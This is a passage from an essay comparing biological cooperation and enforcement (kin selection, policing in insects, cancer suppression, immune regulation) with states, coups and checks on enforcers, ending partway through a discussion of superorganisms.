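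The two experiments differed in more than relatedness, since the 90 lines never went through the stage at which cheating benefits the cheater. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) made the direct comparison in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, using the mould *Neurospora crassa*. One variant could fuse with other individuals and mix its cells with theirs, and the other could not. Cooperation remained high in the lines that could not fuse. In the lines that could, mutants that contributed less to the shared body became more common, and the yield of spores fell to about a third on average.

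Different clones of wild social amoebae rarely share a fruiting body. In *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) genotyped 1,039 spores from 75 wild fruiting bodies, most of them from deer dung. Sixty-nine of the 75 contained a single clone, and average relatedness was 0.975. The team also tested a laboratory mutant that cheats in mixed groups but produces few or no spores alone, and estimated that it could spread only where relatedness was below about 0.25. All 3,316 spores they grew from wild fruiting bodies developed normally. Together, these results make a strong case that high relatedness keeps destructive cheats rare in this species.

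### How much neighbouring nations differ

Nations do not pass through a single founder each generation, and people marry and migrate across their borders. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated how much neighbouring nations differ in genes and culture. They measured culture using answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs and attitudes.

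Their measure, F_ST, is the share of all variation that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if the groups have the same mix of traits, and 1 if everyone in a group is alike and the groups have nothing in common. A trait that helps the group but costs the individual can spread only if

(net gain to the group)/(cost to the individual) > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST

In *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, Khan calculates the right-hand side from the study's median values. It is 311.5 for genes and 14.15 for culture, which correspond to an F_ST of about 0.003 and 0.066. Genetic selection between nations could therefore hardly spread even a very helpful trait, but cultural selection conceivably could. Bell and colleagues acknowledged that genetic differences may have been larger between the smaller groups of the Ice Age.

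Migration helps explain the gap. Handley and Mathew (2020) point out in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* that migrants bring their genes with them but may adopt the customs of the people they join.

It is tempting to put these figures straight into Hamilton's rule. Two citizens of one nation would then be about as closely related, compared with the people next door, as third or fourth cousins. Cultural "relatedness" would be about twenty times higher, but Frank's formula would still give a z* of 0.93. Several assumptions have to hold before F_ST can stand in for r:

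- Costs and benefits must simply add up, so that one more cooperator always pays the same cost and brings the same benefit, however many others cooperate.
- The groups must be large. In a small group each member is a noticeable part of the whole, which raises r above F_ST.
- Survey answers must reflect the traits that matter. Two nations may differ sharply over religion and hardly at all in their readiness to pay taxes.
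- Children or newcomers must take on the trait, and groups that have it must do better than groups that lack it.
- The differences must belong to the groups. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, argue that gradual change across a continent can look like a set of separate groups.

The assumption that effects add up often fails. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, discuss cases where the best move depends on what others do. A driver gains nothing by switching to the side of the road used by oncoming traffic, so drivers keep to the rule even if they are unrelated. Beheim and Bell also show that under some conditions a higher F_ST makes it harder for a group-beneficial trait to spread.

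Handley and Mathew tested whether cultural similarity goes with cooperation among four herding peoples in northern Kenya, who compete for pasture and raid one another's cattle. They compared 49 social norms and found F_ST values of 0.087 to 0.215 between the peoples. They also described situations in which a person could help or harm a stranger, and asked respondents what the person should do. As F_ST between the person's group and the stranger's group rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a respondent would favour cooperation fell by nearly half.

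These answers are about imaginary strangers, and cultural difference was closely correlated with distance (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate. In one exception, the Rendille were readier to cooperate with the Samburu, a different people, than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on friendship with the stronger Samburu.

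### What citizens have in place of kinship

Similar people can want the same thing and fight over it. The philosopher Immanuel Kant cites a pledge attributed to King Francis I of France that he wanted what his rival, the emperor Charles V, wanted, which was Milan. Shared beliefs do not automatically give people a common interest in the way that shared genes do for two clones, where either one's success passes on the genes of both.

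Aktipis therefore rewrites Hamilton's rule for cases where kinship is not what ties people together. In place of r she puts s, for shared fate, which is the stake that one party has in the success of the other. In place of c/b she puts 1/d, where d is how much more the receiver needs the help than the giver does:

s > 1/d

Suppose that after a bad harvest a sack of grain matters twenty times as much to a hungry family as to a neighbour with a full barn. Giving is worthwhile if the neighbour's stake in the family's welfare exceeds 0.05. In an ordinary year, when the sack matters only twice as much to the family, the stake has to exceed 0.5. Shared fate can also be negative, as it is for two candidates who want the same post. It can change within a day, for instance when a common enemy surrenders, whereas the genetic relatedness of two siblings is fixed.

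Repeated dealings give people a stake in each other's goodwill. Suppose you play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a partner who cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, you can expect a total of 30 by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. Cooperation is the better choice whenever that chance is above one half. The threat of retaliation works well between a shopkeeper and a regular customer but badly among millions of taxpayers, who do not know which of the others evade and can retaliate only by evading too, which also hurts the honest.

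Shared risk can give strangers a common interest more directly. In the low-lying Netherlands, farmers long maintained the dikes in sections, and a breach in one section could flood everyone behind the dike, including the farmer who had neglected it. A farmer on slightly higher ground had less to lose and so had more reason to neglect the work.

Partners that depend on each other can cooperate very closely without any kinship, even inside a cell. Mitochondria, which supply most of an animal cell's usable energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Queller and Strassmann call unions of unlike partners, such as a cell's nucleus and its mitochondria, "egalitarian", and hold that mutual dependence controls conflict in them. In the unions they call "fraternal", such as the cells of a body, kinship controls conflict instead. The nucleus and mitochondria also reach the next generation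 in the same egg.

Parts of an organism have different interests when they reach the next generation by different routes. In most flowering plants, mitochondria are passed on through the seed but not the pollen, and some carry mutations that stop the plant from making pollen. Town and countryside also depend on each other, since the town needs food and the countryside needs tools and markets. But they can still quarrel over the price of grain, and a town that finds a cheaper supplier abroad has a smaller stake in its own farmers.

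A shared identity leads people to count the fortunes of strangers as partly their own. About two and a half million men volunteered for the British army in the First World War before conscription began in 1916, and few can have expected a personal gain that matched the risk. A state can help create such an identity. By official figures, people in more than a fifth of France's communes spoke no French in 1863, and compulsory schools later taught the language to their children. A cell shares its body's genes without any such teaching but, unlike a person, cannot come to identify with a new group.

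Institutions can make it in people's interest to cooperate even when they care little about each other. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* (2009), Nicolas Baumard asked why selection between groups is needed to explain large-scale cooperation. He cited the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom as evidence that organised reward and punishment can produce it among selfish individuals. His objection is a good one for present-day states, where employers withhold tax from wages, so payment depends little on how generous or greedy workers are. It doesn't explain how people came to build such institutions or why those who run them should be honest.

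Aktipis's rule is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting what a nation will do. Geneticists can estimate r from DNA before observing any cooperation, but no comparable test measures a citizen's s. If someone infers a high s because people helped each other, that s can't then explain why they helped.

### Arguments that need citizens to be clones

Cells die for the body in huge numbers, but this doesn't show that citizens should be equally ready to die for the state. A skin cell has no offspring to lose, and the body it protects carries its genes. A soldier who dies loses a life and perhaps future children, and the compatriots who survive are hardly closer kin than the people across the border. Soldiers may still have excellent reasons to fight that don't depend on the comparison with cells.

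Menenius Agrippa's fable depends on the same hidden assumption. The belly has no descendants, so it gains nothing in the long run by keeping food from the limbs. Rome's senators, however, could keep land and grain from the plebs and leave them to their own children. The plebs therefore had good reason to insist on tribunes, whom the limbs of a body would not need. It is also a mistake to treat every political conflict as a disease, since a landlord and a tenant can disagree about the rent simply because their interests differ.

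The body's way of sharing does not transfer easily to societies either. The liver releases sugar to the muscles without payment or any record of debt. If 500 unrelated farmers pool their harvests and divide them equally, a farmer who produces an extra sack gets back one five-hundredth of it. The pool may still work if the farmers trust or watch one another, or if they fear famine enough to value the insurance, but the liver example gives no reason to expect it to work otherwise.

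Nationalists have often described the nation as a single family or a people of one blood, whose unity depends on keeping it pure. An F_ST of 0.003 between two neighbouring nations means that about 99.7% of their genetic variation is among people of the same nation, so excluding foreigners would bring citizens hardly any closer to being clones. Cultural uniformity does not guarantee a common interest either. Most Somalis share a language and a religion, yet rival clan militias fought for control of the country after its government collapsed in 1991.

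## Enforcement and the problem of the enforcers

Somalia's militias could keep fighting because no government was left that could disarm them. Enforcement can hold a group together when its members have little common interest, but it requires enforcers. A body's enforcers are cells that share its genes, while a state's are armed people with their own careers and families.

### When policing pays

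The herders in the commons model could only choose how hard to compete. In 1995 Frank gave them a second choice, how much effort to put into policing one another. A member's success becomes

w = (1 − c·a_i) × [a + (1 − a)(z_i/z)] × [1 − (1 − a)z]

Here a_i is the member's policing effort, from 0 to 1, a is the group's average effort, and c sets how much strength policing uses up. As before, z_i is how hard the member competes and z is the average. The first factor is the strength the member has left after policing. The second is its share of the resource. Members split a fraction a of the resource equally and compete for the rest. The third is the group's productivity, which is reduced only by competition that policing fails to suppress.

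Suppose nobody polices yet, so competition has settled at 1 − r and everyone's success is r. A mutant then polices with effort a_i but competes as hard as everyone else. Its relatives in the group tend to police too, so the average effort rises to r·a_i. Putting these values into the formula gives

w = r(1 − c·a_i)(1 + (1 − r)a_i)

For a small effort, this is greater than r whenever 1 − r is greater than c. Policing therefore spreads if

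r < 1 − c

The table shows what happens to a mutant that polices with an effort of 0.1 when c is 0.2.

| Relatedness r | Competition before policing | Success before policing | Change in the mutant's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +6.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.0% |

Close relatives already limit how much of the resource they take, so policing them uses up more of it than it saves. Policing is worthwhile among individuals who are barely related, even if it helps only slightly, because they otherwise waste most of the resource.

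The result depends on how policing reduces the success of the member who does it. In Frank's formula the member loses a fraction of its success, so the loss is tiny in a group where everyone is doing badly. If each unit of effort instead takes away a fixed amount c, policing spreads only when r(1 − r) > c. With c at 0.1, r has to lie between about 0.11 and 0.89. Ten unrelated herders, whose r is 0.1, fall just short of this range, and a volunteer tax inspector among ten million strangers would bear the whole loss and gain almost nothing. Policing is then most needed where nobody has a reason to do it unpaid, which helps to explain why states hire police officers.

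Frank also found that small differences in resources lead to large differences in how much members police. The strong give up relatively little by policing, so they do most of it. Enforcement then takes fewer resources, but it is controlled by the members whom the others can least resist.

### The body's layers of enforcement

An animal's body has many checks on its cells, although Frank's model seems to predict that clones will not police one another. Mutation explains the discrepancy, because it makes a cheating cell differ from its neighbours in the gene responsible for the cheating. Animals inherit their checks through the germline, so selection among animals can favour those that suppress tumours well.

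Some of the checks operate inside the cell, where proteins detect broken or incompletely copied DNA before and during division and halt the process. One of them, p53, which is encoded by the gene TP53, gives the cell time to make repairs. If the damage is too severe, p53 can make the cell destroy itself or stop dividing for good. Aktipis and colleagues describe the checks on division as redundant. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous cell in a thousand, together they miss only one in a billion. In practice the checks are not fully independent, because p53 takes part in several of them, and a cell that loses it may escape more than one at once.

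The structure of tissues limits the damage when these checks fail. In the small intestine, stem cells sit at the bottom of tiny pits. Their descendants move upwards and fall off within about a week, so a mutation in a descendant usually leaves the body before it can do harm. Aktipis argues that bodies restrict lasting division to a few stem-like cells largely to prevent somatic evolution. A state does something similar when it moves customs officers between ports before they can build a network of bribes.

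Immune cells provide another check. Body cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells called killer T cells destroy cells whose fragments look foreign or abnormal. People who take drugs to stop their immune system from rejecting a transplanted organ get about twice as many cancers as other people, although viruses cause much of the excess.

*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) calls a cell's self-destruction "self-enforcement". States can rarely count on offenders to punish themselves, so they need many more outside enforcers for the same number of offences.

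### Elephants and Peto's paradox

If every cell had the same chance of starting a cancer, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. If 1% of animals in a small species developed cancer, an animal in a species with a thousand times as many cells would have a 0.99^1,000 chance of avoiding cancer, or about one in 23,000. Yet whales and elephants commonly live for decades. Biologists call this puzzle Peto's paradox, after the British epidemiologist Richard Peto.

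Within a species, the expected pattern does appear. Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that taller people get more cancer than shorter people. Differences between species are harder to interpret. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* cites evidence that larger mammals get less cancer, while *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* finds that larger species get more. In the latter analysis, Asian elephants have less cancer than expected, but not exceptionally little. Lineages that evolved large bodies quickly have less cancer than their size would suggest, and this effect lowers the predicted rate for Asian elephants by 56%.

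Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto predicted risk should rise in proportion to the number of cells, and never said that size makes no difference. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, likewise objects that a small increase with size does not remove the paradox, because the predicted increase is enormous. They are right that the gap between the predicted and observed increases needs explaining, since on either reading of the data a cell in an elephant must be far less likely to start a fatal cancer than a cell in a mouse.

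Extra copies of the gene TP53 may be part of the explanation. Elephants have 20 copies and humans have one, according to *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* (or 40 and two, if one counts the copies from each parent separately). Ågren and colleagues report that elephant cells destroy themselves much more readily than human cells when their DNA is damaged. This fits the idea that larger bodies need stronger suppression, but it does not show how much of the elephant's protection comes from the extra copies. Large animals also burn energy more slowly per cell, which may reduce the damage to their DNA.

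The lesson does not carry over directly to large states. One successful tumour can kill an animal, so the more cells an animal has, the safer each cell must be. A country with a thousand times as many taxpayers will have more evaders, but it will also have a thousand times as many honest taxpayers to make up the loss, so individual taxpayers do not need to be more honest. The argument applies better to coups, since a single successful one can bring down a government of any size.

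### Policing among bees and wasps

In bees, ants and wasps, an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a honeybee worker can have sons even though she cannot mate. Other workers usually find these eggs and eat them.

Relatedness gives the workers a motive to police one another. On the scale Frank uses, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her relatedness to another worker's sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the number of males the queen has mated with. The second figure is 0.75 if the queen mated once, 0.5 if twice and 0.3 if ten times, which is roughly the number for honeybee queens. When the queen has mated with more than two males, workers do better to raise her sons and eat the eggs that other workers lay.

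Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody stopped them. In a large colony, selection would stabilize the share at (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the relatedness among workers. For honeybees r is 0.3, which gives 54%, but in colonies with a queen only 0.01–0.1% of workers lay.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) examined whether policing could explain such restraint in honeybees and nine species of wasp. They measured its effectiveness by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. If workers' eggs survive half as often, policing is 50% effective. The table gives five of the ten species.

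| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

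Across the ten species, fewer workers were fertile where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More were fertile where workers were more closely related, the reverse of what one would expect if kinship alone kept them sterile. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, fewer workers were fertile where they were more closely related, so kinship still limits worker reproduction, but policing masks its effect.

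Ten species is a small sample, and losing a queen changes more than policing. The colony will die, so a final batch of sons is the workers' last chance to reproduce. Still, the results agree well with the theory, and they held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for the species' shared ancestry.

Biologists are less sure why workers police. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes a survey of 50 species in which Rob Hammond and Laurent Keller found that queens produced most males however closely the workers were related. They concluded that policing may also benefit the colony because egg-laying workers do less for it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a later analysis of more than 100 species that did find a link with relatedness. But relatedness cannot fully explain policing. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports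 that workers of one ant species begin to destroy one another's eggs only when the colony has grown large, although their relatedness stays the same.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that "anarchistic" honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs chemically mimic a queen's. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, who does much of the policing in their colonies.

Prevention can greatly reduce the need for punishment. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by controlling their food, and only about one female larva in 10,000 does. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, future queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so the workers have no such control. Up to a fifth of the females develop into queens, and the workers kill the surplus. In states, withholding tax from wages similarly reduces the need to pursue evaders afterwards.

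### From insects to people

Wenseleers and Ratnieks suggest that their results support the claim that better law enforcement reduces antisocial behaviour, which is hard to prove for humans. But egg-eating changes behaviour mainly through natural selection over many generations, whereas people can respond to a new penalty within days, as the diplomats in New York did. People can also resent a penalty or organise against it.

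*A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli 2011) tests the theory on Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police forces. It uses small populations and low shares of foreigners as a stand-in for high relatedness. Cantons that scored higher on this measure had less crime and spent less on police per person. Geneva spent about 790 francs per person and recorded 141 crimes per thousand people, while tiny Appenzell Innerrhoden spent about 240 francs and recorded 27.

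These figures alone might suggest that police cause crime, so Kümmerli compared changes between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that raised police spending and rose in the 6 that cut it. This is weak support for deterrence, since the cantons were few and differed in many other ways, and Kümmerli warns against firm conclusions about causes. The stand-in for relatedness is weaker still, because an index based on population and foreigners will pick out big cities, which also have more visitors, nightlife and shops to steal from.

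Enforcement also works between partners with no kinship at all, which makes it more relevant to states than self-sacrifice among clones. Ågren and colleagues give examples from every level of life:

- The P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome, spread among American fruit flies in the twentieth century. In less than 40 years, the flies evolved a way to silence it.
- Fig trees can drop fruit in which a wasp has laid eggs without pollinating the flowers. Wasps pollinate more reliably in the fig species that do this most.
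- The bobtail squid takes in glowing bacteria from the sea in each generation and excludes those that give no light.

They also built six mathematical models, for systems ranging from early replicating molecules to plants and pollinators, and found that in all six, enforcement evolved under a wide range of conditions. They add that enforcement takes less effort when one party is much more powerful, as the squid is.

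Their definition covers any action that evolved at least partly to reduce selfishness, including choosing better partners. Critics objected that this was too broad. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020), in *Reply to: Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful*, found "no merit" in the objection. The broad definition may be useful in biology, but the squid resembles an employer choosing among applicants more than a state policing its citizens, most of whom it cannot simply turn away.

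### How the body restrains its immune cells

A T cell recognises its target with a receptor that it assembles largely at random from pieces of genes. This lets the body respond to germs it has never met, but some receptors inevitably fit the body's own proteins. Several safeguards stop most of these cells from attacking healthy tissue:

1. T cells mature in the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone. Cells there display fragments of the body's own proteins, including many that otherwise occur only in distant organs. Most T cells that bind strongly to them die.
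2. Some self-reactive cells escape. To become active, they normally need a second signal from other immune cells, which give it mainly when they detect infection or damage.
3. Regulatory T cells hold back other immune cells that would otherwise attack the body.

The immunologist Shimon Sakaguchi identified regulatory T cells in 1995. He and his colleagues took T cells from healthy mice, removed those that carried a particular surface protein, and gave the rest to mice that had no T cells of their own. The recipients developed autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body, unless they also received the removed cells. In 2001 Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced a fatal autoimmune disease in mice to the gene *Foxp3*, and a severe disease of young boys to the human version. Sakaguchi and other researchers then showed that this gene controls the development of regulatory T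 cells. Sakaguchi, Brunkow and Ramsdell shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

Regulatory T cells restrain the immune system, but this can also protect tumours. Some cancer drugs block other restraints on the immune system, and patients who take them often develop inflammation of the skin, gut or glands. A more aggressive immune system attacks more tumour cells but also harms more healthy ones.

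### When most of the accused are innocent

The same trade-off affects any search for rare offenders, whether they are cells, citizens or AI agents. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 members are defectors, and a test catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent members | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

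The test flags about 10,000 members, and only about 1% of them are guilty. It gives the correct result for 99% of the members it examines, but there are so many innocent members that a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are defectors.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it has the same error rates and examines only the 10,098 members already flagged, about 98 defectors and 100 innocent members will fail both, so about half of the accused are then guilty. A third independent test leaves about 97 defectors and one innocent member. A second test that just repeats the first on the same evidence clears nobody.

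A T cell's need for a second signal before it activates helps protect the body's healthy cells from mistaken attack. Courts can similarly protect the accused from wrongful punishment, provided they examine the evidence afresh. Due process, the fair procedure a state must follow before it punishes someone, commonly includes notice of the charge, a hearing before an impartial judge and a chance to appeal.

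These safeguards failed at the Dutch tax authority, which for years wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made many repay tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a missing signature. Parents often could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and the highest administrative court long accepted the authority's harsh reading of the law. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

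Mistakes also have more serious consequences in a state than in a body. A liver can lose 10,000 healthy cells and replace them without any effect on the animal. A state that imprisons 10,000 innocent people has done each of them a serious wrong, even if crime falls. The state therefore has reason to require much stronger evidence than a body needs.

### Enforcers with interests of their own

Apart from the rearranged genes for its receptor, a killer T cell has nearly the same genome as the liver cell it inspects, and its genes reach the next generation by the same route. It therefore gains nothing in the long run by taking more than its share from the liver. Immune cells can defect, as in leukaemias and lymphomas, but each case arises from mutations in a single cell lineage, not from an incentive shared by all T cells.

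Insect police have more to gain for themselves. In the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, the queen does some of the policing, and workers that lay their own eggs do much of the rest. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) uses "corruption" for this situation, in which punishers defect without being punished. Earlier models had suggested that corruption could be useful, because a punisher who profits from defecting has a reason to keep everyone else cooperating.

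In their simulations, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin added a small transfer of 0.01 from ordinary cooperators to punishers. By comparison, a defector gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator, and a punisher loses 0.2 by punishing someone. If ordinary defectors lose 5 when punished but corrupt punishers lose only 1, corruption can last and honest policing cannot. The reverse is true if both lose 5. Even populations that began with almost nothing but corrupt punishers became honest in up to 80% of runs, most often when the two penalties were about equal.

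This is a good argument against lenient treatment of police officers who break the law, although it rests on a simple game and assumes that somebody can punish the punishers. That assumption is plausible for wasps of similar strength, but much less so for a secret police force. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* describes a model in which power varies. A powerful and selfish minority keeps everyone else cooperative when power is very unequal, while the group as a whole does the punishing when power is more equal.

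Human enforcers can see these opportunities and plan to exploit them. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. Julianus ruled for about nine weeks before a general marched on Rome and replaced him.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a government can also overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and many concluded from it that governments facing dangerous enemies run the greatest risk of a coup, because they need the strongest armies. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue that this is mistaken, because generals who seize power must then fight the same enemy after a struggle that has weakened their own side.

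Invented figures, much simpler than their model, illustrate the reasoning. Suppose power is worth 10 to the generals, a coup succeeds half the time, and the government pays them 4 for loyalty. They can enjoy either reward only if the enemy is then defeated.

| | Weak enemy | Strong enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of defeating the enemy if the army is loyal | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of defeating the enemy after a coup | 90% | 30% |
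| Expected value of loyalty | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Expected value of a coup | 4.5 | 1.5 |

When paid 4, the generals stay loyal if the enemy is strong but rebel if it is weak. A ruler who knows the enemy is weak can prevent the coup by raising their pay to 5, which makes loyalty worth 4.75. The ruler risks a coup by paying 4 in the mistaken belief that the enemy is strong, when the generals know it is weak. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute disloyalty to uncertainty about threats rather than to the threats themselves.

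Their argument is theoretical and assumes that generals calmly weigh their prospects. Paying an army well may also fail to protect citizens, since the army may be loyal to a dictator. The body's T cells need no comparable incentive, because they could gain nothing by turning against it.

### Who guards the guardians?

The Roman poet Juvenal, joking about men who set guards over their wives, asked who would guard the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Economists had designed rules under which selfish people would produce good results, but had often assumed that someone would enforce them. If a police officer can take bribes, an inspector must watch the officer, but the inspector can also take bribes, and so on without end.

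Hurwicz thought that the chain of enforcers could end with people who would enforce the rules out of conviction, even at some disadvantage to themselves. Such people exist, but a constitution cannot guarantee that they will hold the right posts. Another solution is to have the guardians check one another so that none is the last, which is roughly how the separation of powers works. One body makes the laws, another carries them out and a third judges disputes, and each can obstruct the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788.

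Some states restrain their enforcers through specific legal rules. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep an army must regularly ask Congress for money. Judges who hold office for life can rule against the government without losing their jobs. Courts can order officials to release a prisoner held unlawfully. Elections let the people whom the state polices dismiss those who direct the police.

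South Korea's institutions had to restrain the president after Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members climbed fences to get in, and within hours all 190 who were present voted to lift the decree. The soldiers withdrew. The Assembly impeached Yoon, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and voters chose a successor in June. The legislators had no troops, and their vote worked because soldiers and officials accepted it. A circle of institutions therefore still depends on some of Hurwicz's people of conviction. It can also fail if one party controls every institution in it.

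Regulatory T cells are the closest thing in the body to a check on the enforcers, but they only slightly resemble a court. They correct errors in a system whose parts already share an interest, so they do not need to protect the liver from other T cells pursuing interests of their own. A liver cell also cannot appeal to them, and they give no reasons that another cell could challenge. Elections have even less of an equivalent in the body, because cells cannot choose to replace their immune system.

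### Is repression an autoimmune disease?

People sometimes compare a state that turns its police on its own citizens to a body with an autoimmune disease. In both, enforcers harm the members they are supposed to protect. The comparison is useful when the causes are also similar, as they sometimes are.

Rheumatic fever can follow a throat infection with streptococcus bacteria. Some of the bacteria's proteins resemble proteins in the heart, so the immune response to the infection may damage the heart's valves. In 1942, after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast into camps. Both responses harmed harmless targets because they relied on resemblance to an enemy, which was poor evidence of a threat. But officials could have examined people individually, and prejudice was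 part of the reason they did not. In 1988 Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000, a form of redress that has no equivalent in the body.

Much repression happens instead because it helps rulers keep power, whereas T cells that attack a heart valve gain no such advantage. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 and well over 150,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million people. It often correctly identified people who had criticised the government, applied to leave or helped others to escape, and the ruling party wanted to stop them because they threatened its hold on power.

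The two causes call for opposite remedies. A treatment that enabled immune cells to distinguish heart tissue from streptococcus without error would prevent rheumatic fever. But the Stasi would have been more dangerous with an equally accurate test for dissidents, because it could have arrested every critic of the government without wasting time on anyone else.

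## Whether a nation-state is an organism in the biologist's sense

The Stasi protected a ruling party whose interests clashed with those of many East Germans. In the free election of March 1990, the party, under a new name, won about 16% of the vote. Biologists who define an organism by how well its parts cooperate would count this clash against calling East Germany an organism. But bodies contain conflict too, so the definition has to specify how much conflict an organism can contain.

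### Cooperation as the test

In *Beyond society* (2009), Queller and Strassmann propose defining an organism by near-unanimous cooperation among its parts. On this view an organism need not be in one piece, grow from a single cell or set aside a germline. Its parts need not be close relatives or even belong to one species. Some insect colonies and some partnerships between species therefore count as organisms. Spencer worked hard to explain away the scattering of citizens over a territory, but this definition does not disqualify a nation-state on that ground.

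Their follow-up, *The social organism: Congresses, parties, and committees* (2010), adds that an organism must strongly control its internal conflicts, and that its parts must not belong to a larger, equally unified unit. The last condition excludes the liver, whose cells cooperate closely but belong to an animal.

*Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* treats being an organism as a matter of degree, because cooperation comes in degrees. Whether something is an organism can also depend on circumstances. *Contextual organismality* points out that microbes usually seen as competitors may cooperate closely when they starve.

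A single cell can contain both a fraternal union, which joins like units, and an egalitarian union, which joins unlike units. The nucleus and mitochondria form an egalitarian union, but Queller and Strassmann class the union among the mitochondria as fraternal.

A state does not fit well as either a fraternal or an egalitarian organism. Its citizens are units of the same kind, like the members of a fraternal organism, but they lack the close kinship that normally holds such an organism together. They depend on each other's trades, as the partners in an egalitarian organism depend on each other's functions, but a baker can retrain as a clerk and compete for a clerk's job, whereas a mitochondrion cannot take over the work of the nucleus.

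### The parliament of genes

Even the genes of one animal can have conflicting interests. In 1971 the American biologist Egbert Leigh compared them to a parliament, in which each member pursues its own interest but the others combine to suppress any member that harms them.

The *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes in mice, is an example of conflict between genes in the same organism. A male with one copy would normally pass it to half of his offspring, but he often passes it to 90% or more because it disables the sperm that lack it. Males with two copies are sterile or die as embryos. Genes on other chromosomes gain nothing from this bias, and fewer copies of them are passed on when their carriers have fewer young. A variant on another chromosome that restores equal inheritance therefore tends to spread. Such a variant can arise in many places in the genome because the bias harms far more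 genes than it benefits.

Strassmann and Queller extend the metaphor to include parties, which have different interests, and committees, which work on particular tasks. The growth of a mouse embryo illustrates both. A female's litters may have different fathers, so an embryo's paternal genes benefit more than its maternal genes when it draws food from its mother. The paternal copy of the gene *Igf2* makes the embryo grow, while the maternal copy is silent. The maternal copy of *Igf2r* helps to remove the growth factor that *Igf2* produces. The paternal and maternal genes are thus two parties with conflicting interests in the committee that controls growth. They have no comparable conflict over the genes that build the eye, because both benefit equally from a mouse that can see.

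The metaphor of genes as a parliament comes from politics, so it cannot serve as evidence about politics. It also leaves out that a majority in a real parliament can vote itself subsidies at everyone else's expense, which is why many constitutions protect minorities from the majority. In an animal, by contrast, most genes have the same even chance of entering an egg or sperm, so what benefits the majority of them usually benefits the animal.

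### Gardner and Grafen's stricter condition

A superorganism is a group of organisms integrated enough to be treated as one organism. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), define it more exactly as a group with its own adaptations, meaning traits that natural selection has shaped as if to maximise the group's reproduction. They distinguish such adaptation from group selection, which requires only that some groups leave more descendants than others.

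An equation by the American theorist George Price separates the two levels at which selection can act:

Δp = cov(w_i, p_i) + E[cov(w_ij, p_ij)]

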